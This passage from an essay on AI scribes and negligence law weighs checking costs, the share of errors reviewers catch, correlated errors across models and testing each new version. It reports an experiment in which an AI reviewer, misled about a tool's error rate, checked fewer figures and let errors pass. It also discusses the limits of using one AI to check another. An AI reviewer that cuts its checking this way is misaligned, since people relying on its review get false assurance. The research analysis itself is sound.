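The answer depends on the prices used. If a severe error cost less than about $555, even the 30-second review would not be worth its cost. An overdose that kills a patient costs far more than $1,000, which would justify much more checking. Courts rarely do this arithmetic openly, and American malpractice law has traditionally relied on professional custom instead. Still, the formula is a good test of whether a custom makes sense.

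Lijo uses a similar comparison to calculate the error rate below which checking takes more time than it saves. Suppose checking a draft for errors takes five minutes on average, fixing an error takes 10, and dealing with one that slips through takes 600. The threshold is 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85% of drafts. This acceptable error rate depends on the time spent checking and the consequences of a mistake, with no human baseline. Before they stop checking on this basis, users would need evidence that the tool's error rate is below the threshold. For 95% confidence, that means 352 checked drafts without an error.

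### How much reviewers catch

The 70% catch rate in the example is a plausible middle value. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in health care, cites a study in which human editing cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a fall of nearly 90%. But garbled speech is fairly easy to spot, and clinicians in another study caught only about half of the omissions in AI summaries. A reviewer may also share the AI's blind spots. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions in the AI's drafts. Physicians writing the same notes by hand also left out these items in 21 of 36 notes. The paper concludes that the items were probably unimportant, but physicians are also unlikely to notice the absence of something they would not have written themselves.

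A wrong dose can look like a right one, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of severe errors. If the hospital's reviewer caught 70% of the minor errors but only 40% of the severe ones, 12 severe and 24 minor errors would remain. The harm would be 1,224, slightly more than the harm from unreviewed staff.

Reviewers also tend to miss more when errors are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The AI in the example is wrong on 1% of statements, so a 30% miss rate fits that case, although reading letters is different from searching images. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) notes that targets are rarer still in cancer screening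 and airport baggage checks. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible to this effect, and that it is hard to reduce.

A more accurate tool can therefore leave patients no safer, as in the earlier example of the two AI scribes. Lijo predicts a similar result even for a perfectly rational reviewer, because they would spend less time checking a better tool. In this model, improvements make the work faster but the same number of errors gets through, until the tool is good enough that the reviewer stops checking it.

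Reviewers check less well when they are given an inaccurate error rate. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written financial briefs, each containing nine figures, against company filings. When the instructions put the error rate at a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief than when they gave the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. People may behave differently, but a supplier that understates its error rate could plausibly cause harm by reducing checking as well as by misleading buyers.

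A hospital can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting known errors in some of the letters and removing them before the letters go out. This costs little, so it would usually be justified under the Hand formula. It would also answer the main objection to required checks by giving the hospital evidence that its review works.

### The same error in a thousand hospitals

Different staff make different mistakes, but an AI with a wrong maximum dose for one drug may repeat it in every hospital that uses it. The average harm could be the same as if the errors were scattered, but many patients could be hurt before anyone notices the pattern, because each hospital sees only a few cases. Once someone finds the mistake, though, a single correction can fix it everywhere.

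The number of hospitals using an AI affects who should take precautions. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use the AI for 10,000 statements, and the developer could halve the severe errors for $2 million. That would prevent $10,000 of harm at each hospital, so no hospital would pay for it alone. It would prevent $10 million of harm across all of them, so under the Hand formula the developer would be negligent not to do it. A court that counted only one hospital's losses would reach the opposite conclusion.

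Checking one AI with another may help less than expected. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting, which is a different task from answering factual questions. Across 568 forecasting questions, the errors of three leading companies' models were strongly correlated, from 0.74 to 0.82.

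Random guessing is probably too low a baseline for agreement between models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models, and some questions are hard for all of them. A tempting wrong answer would also attract people. This weakens the claim that the models are unusually alike, but it doesn't make a second model a better checker. If the second model has the same false information that caused 12 of the AI's 20 severe errors, it can catch at most eight of them.

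A rule that pushed every hospital towards the best available system would make this problem worse, because they would all end up with the same errors.

### Rates that change with each version

The hospital needs a new test for each update. To be 95% confident that a new version makes severe errors no more often than the staff's rate of 1 in 1,000, it would have to check about 3,000 statements and find no severe errors. That is feasible for letters, but testing for rarer harms is much harder.

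Fathom argues that AI will have changed so much by the time a case reaches trial that companies are unlikely to learn from the verdict what reasonable care then requires. The delay is a particular problem for the best-available rule, because the court would have to work out which system was the best available on a date several years earlier. Fixed ceilings and harm caps are easier to apply to an old version, if someone kept its test results. Strict liability, which Choi favours for now, would avoid the problem because the developer would pay for the harm whatever the version's error rate.

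The human baseline can change too. If staff get used to editing AI drafts, they may get worse at writing letters on their own, and the AI would then pass a parity test more easily without having improved. After a few years the hospital might have nobody left who writes letters unaided. The hospital would be sensible to measure its staff's error rate before introducing the tool and keep the result.

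Britain plans to keep measuring self-driving vehicles after approving them, and the government will have to publish a yearly report on how they perform against the safety principles. A hospital could get more frequent checks of its AI with a contract that requires the supplier to repeat an agreed test before each update goes live.
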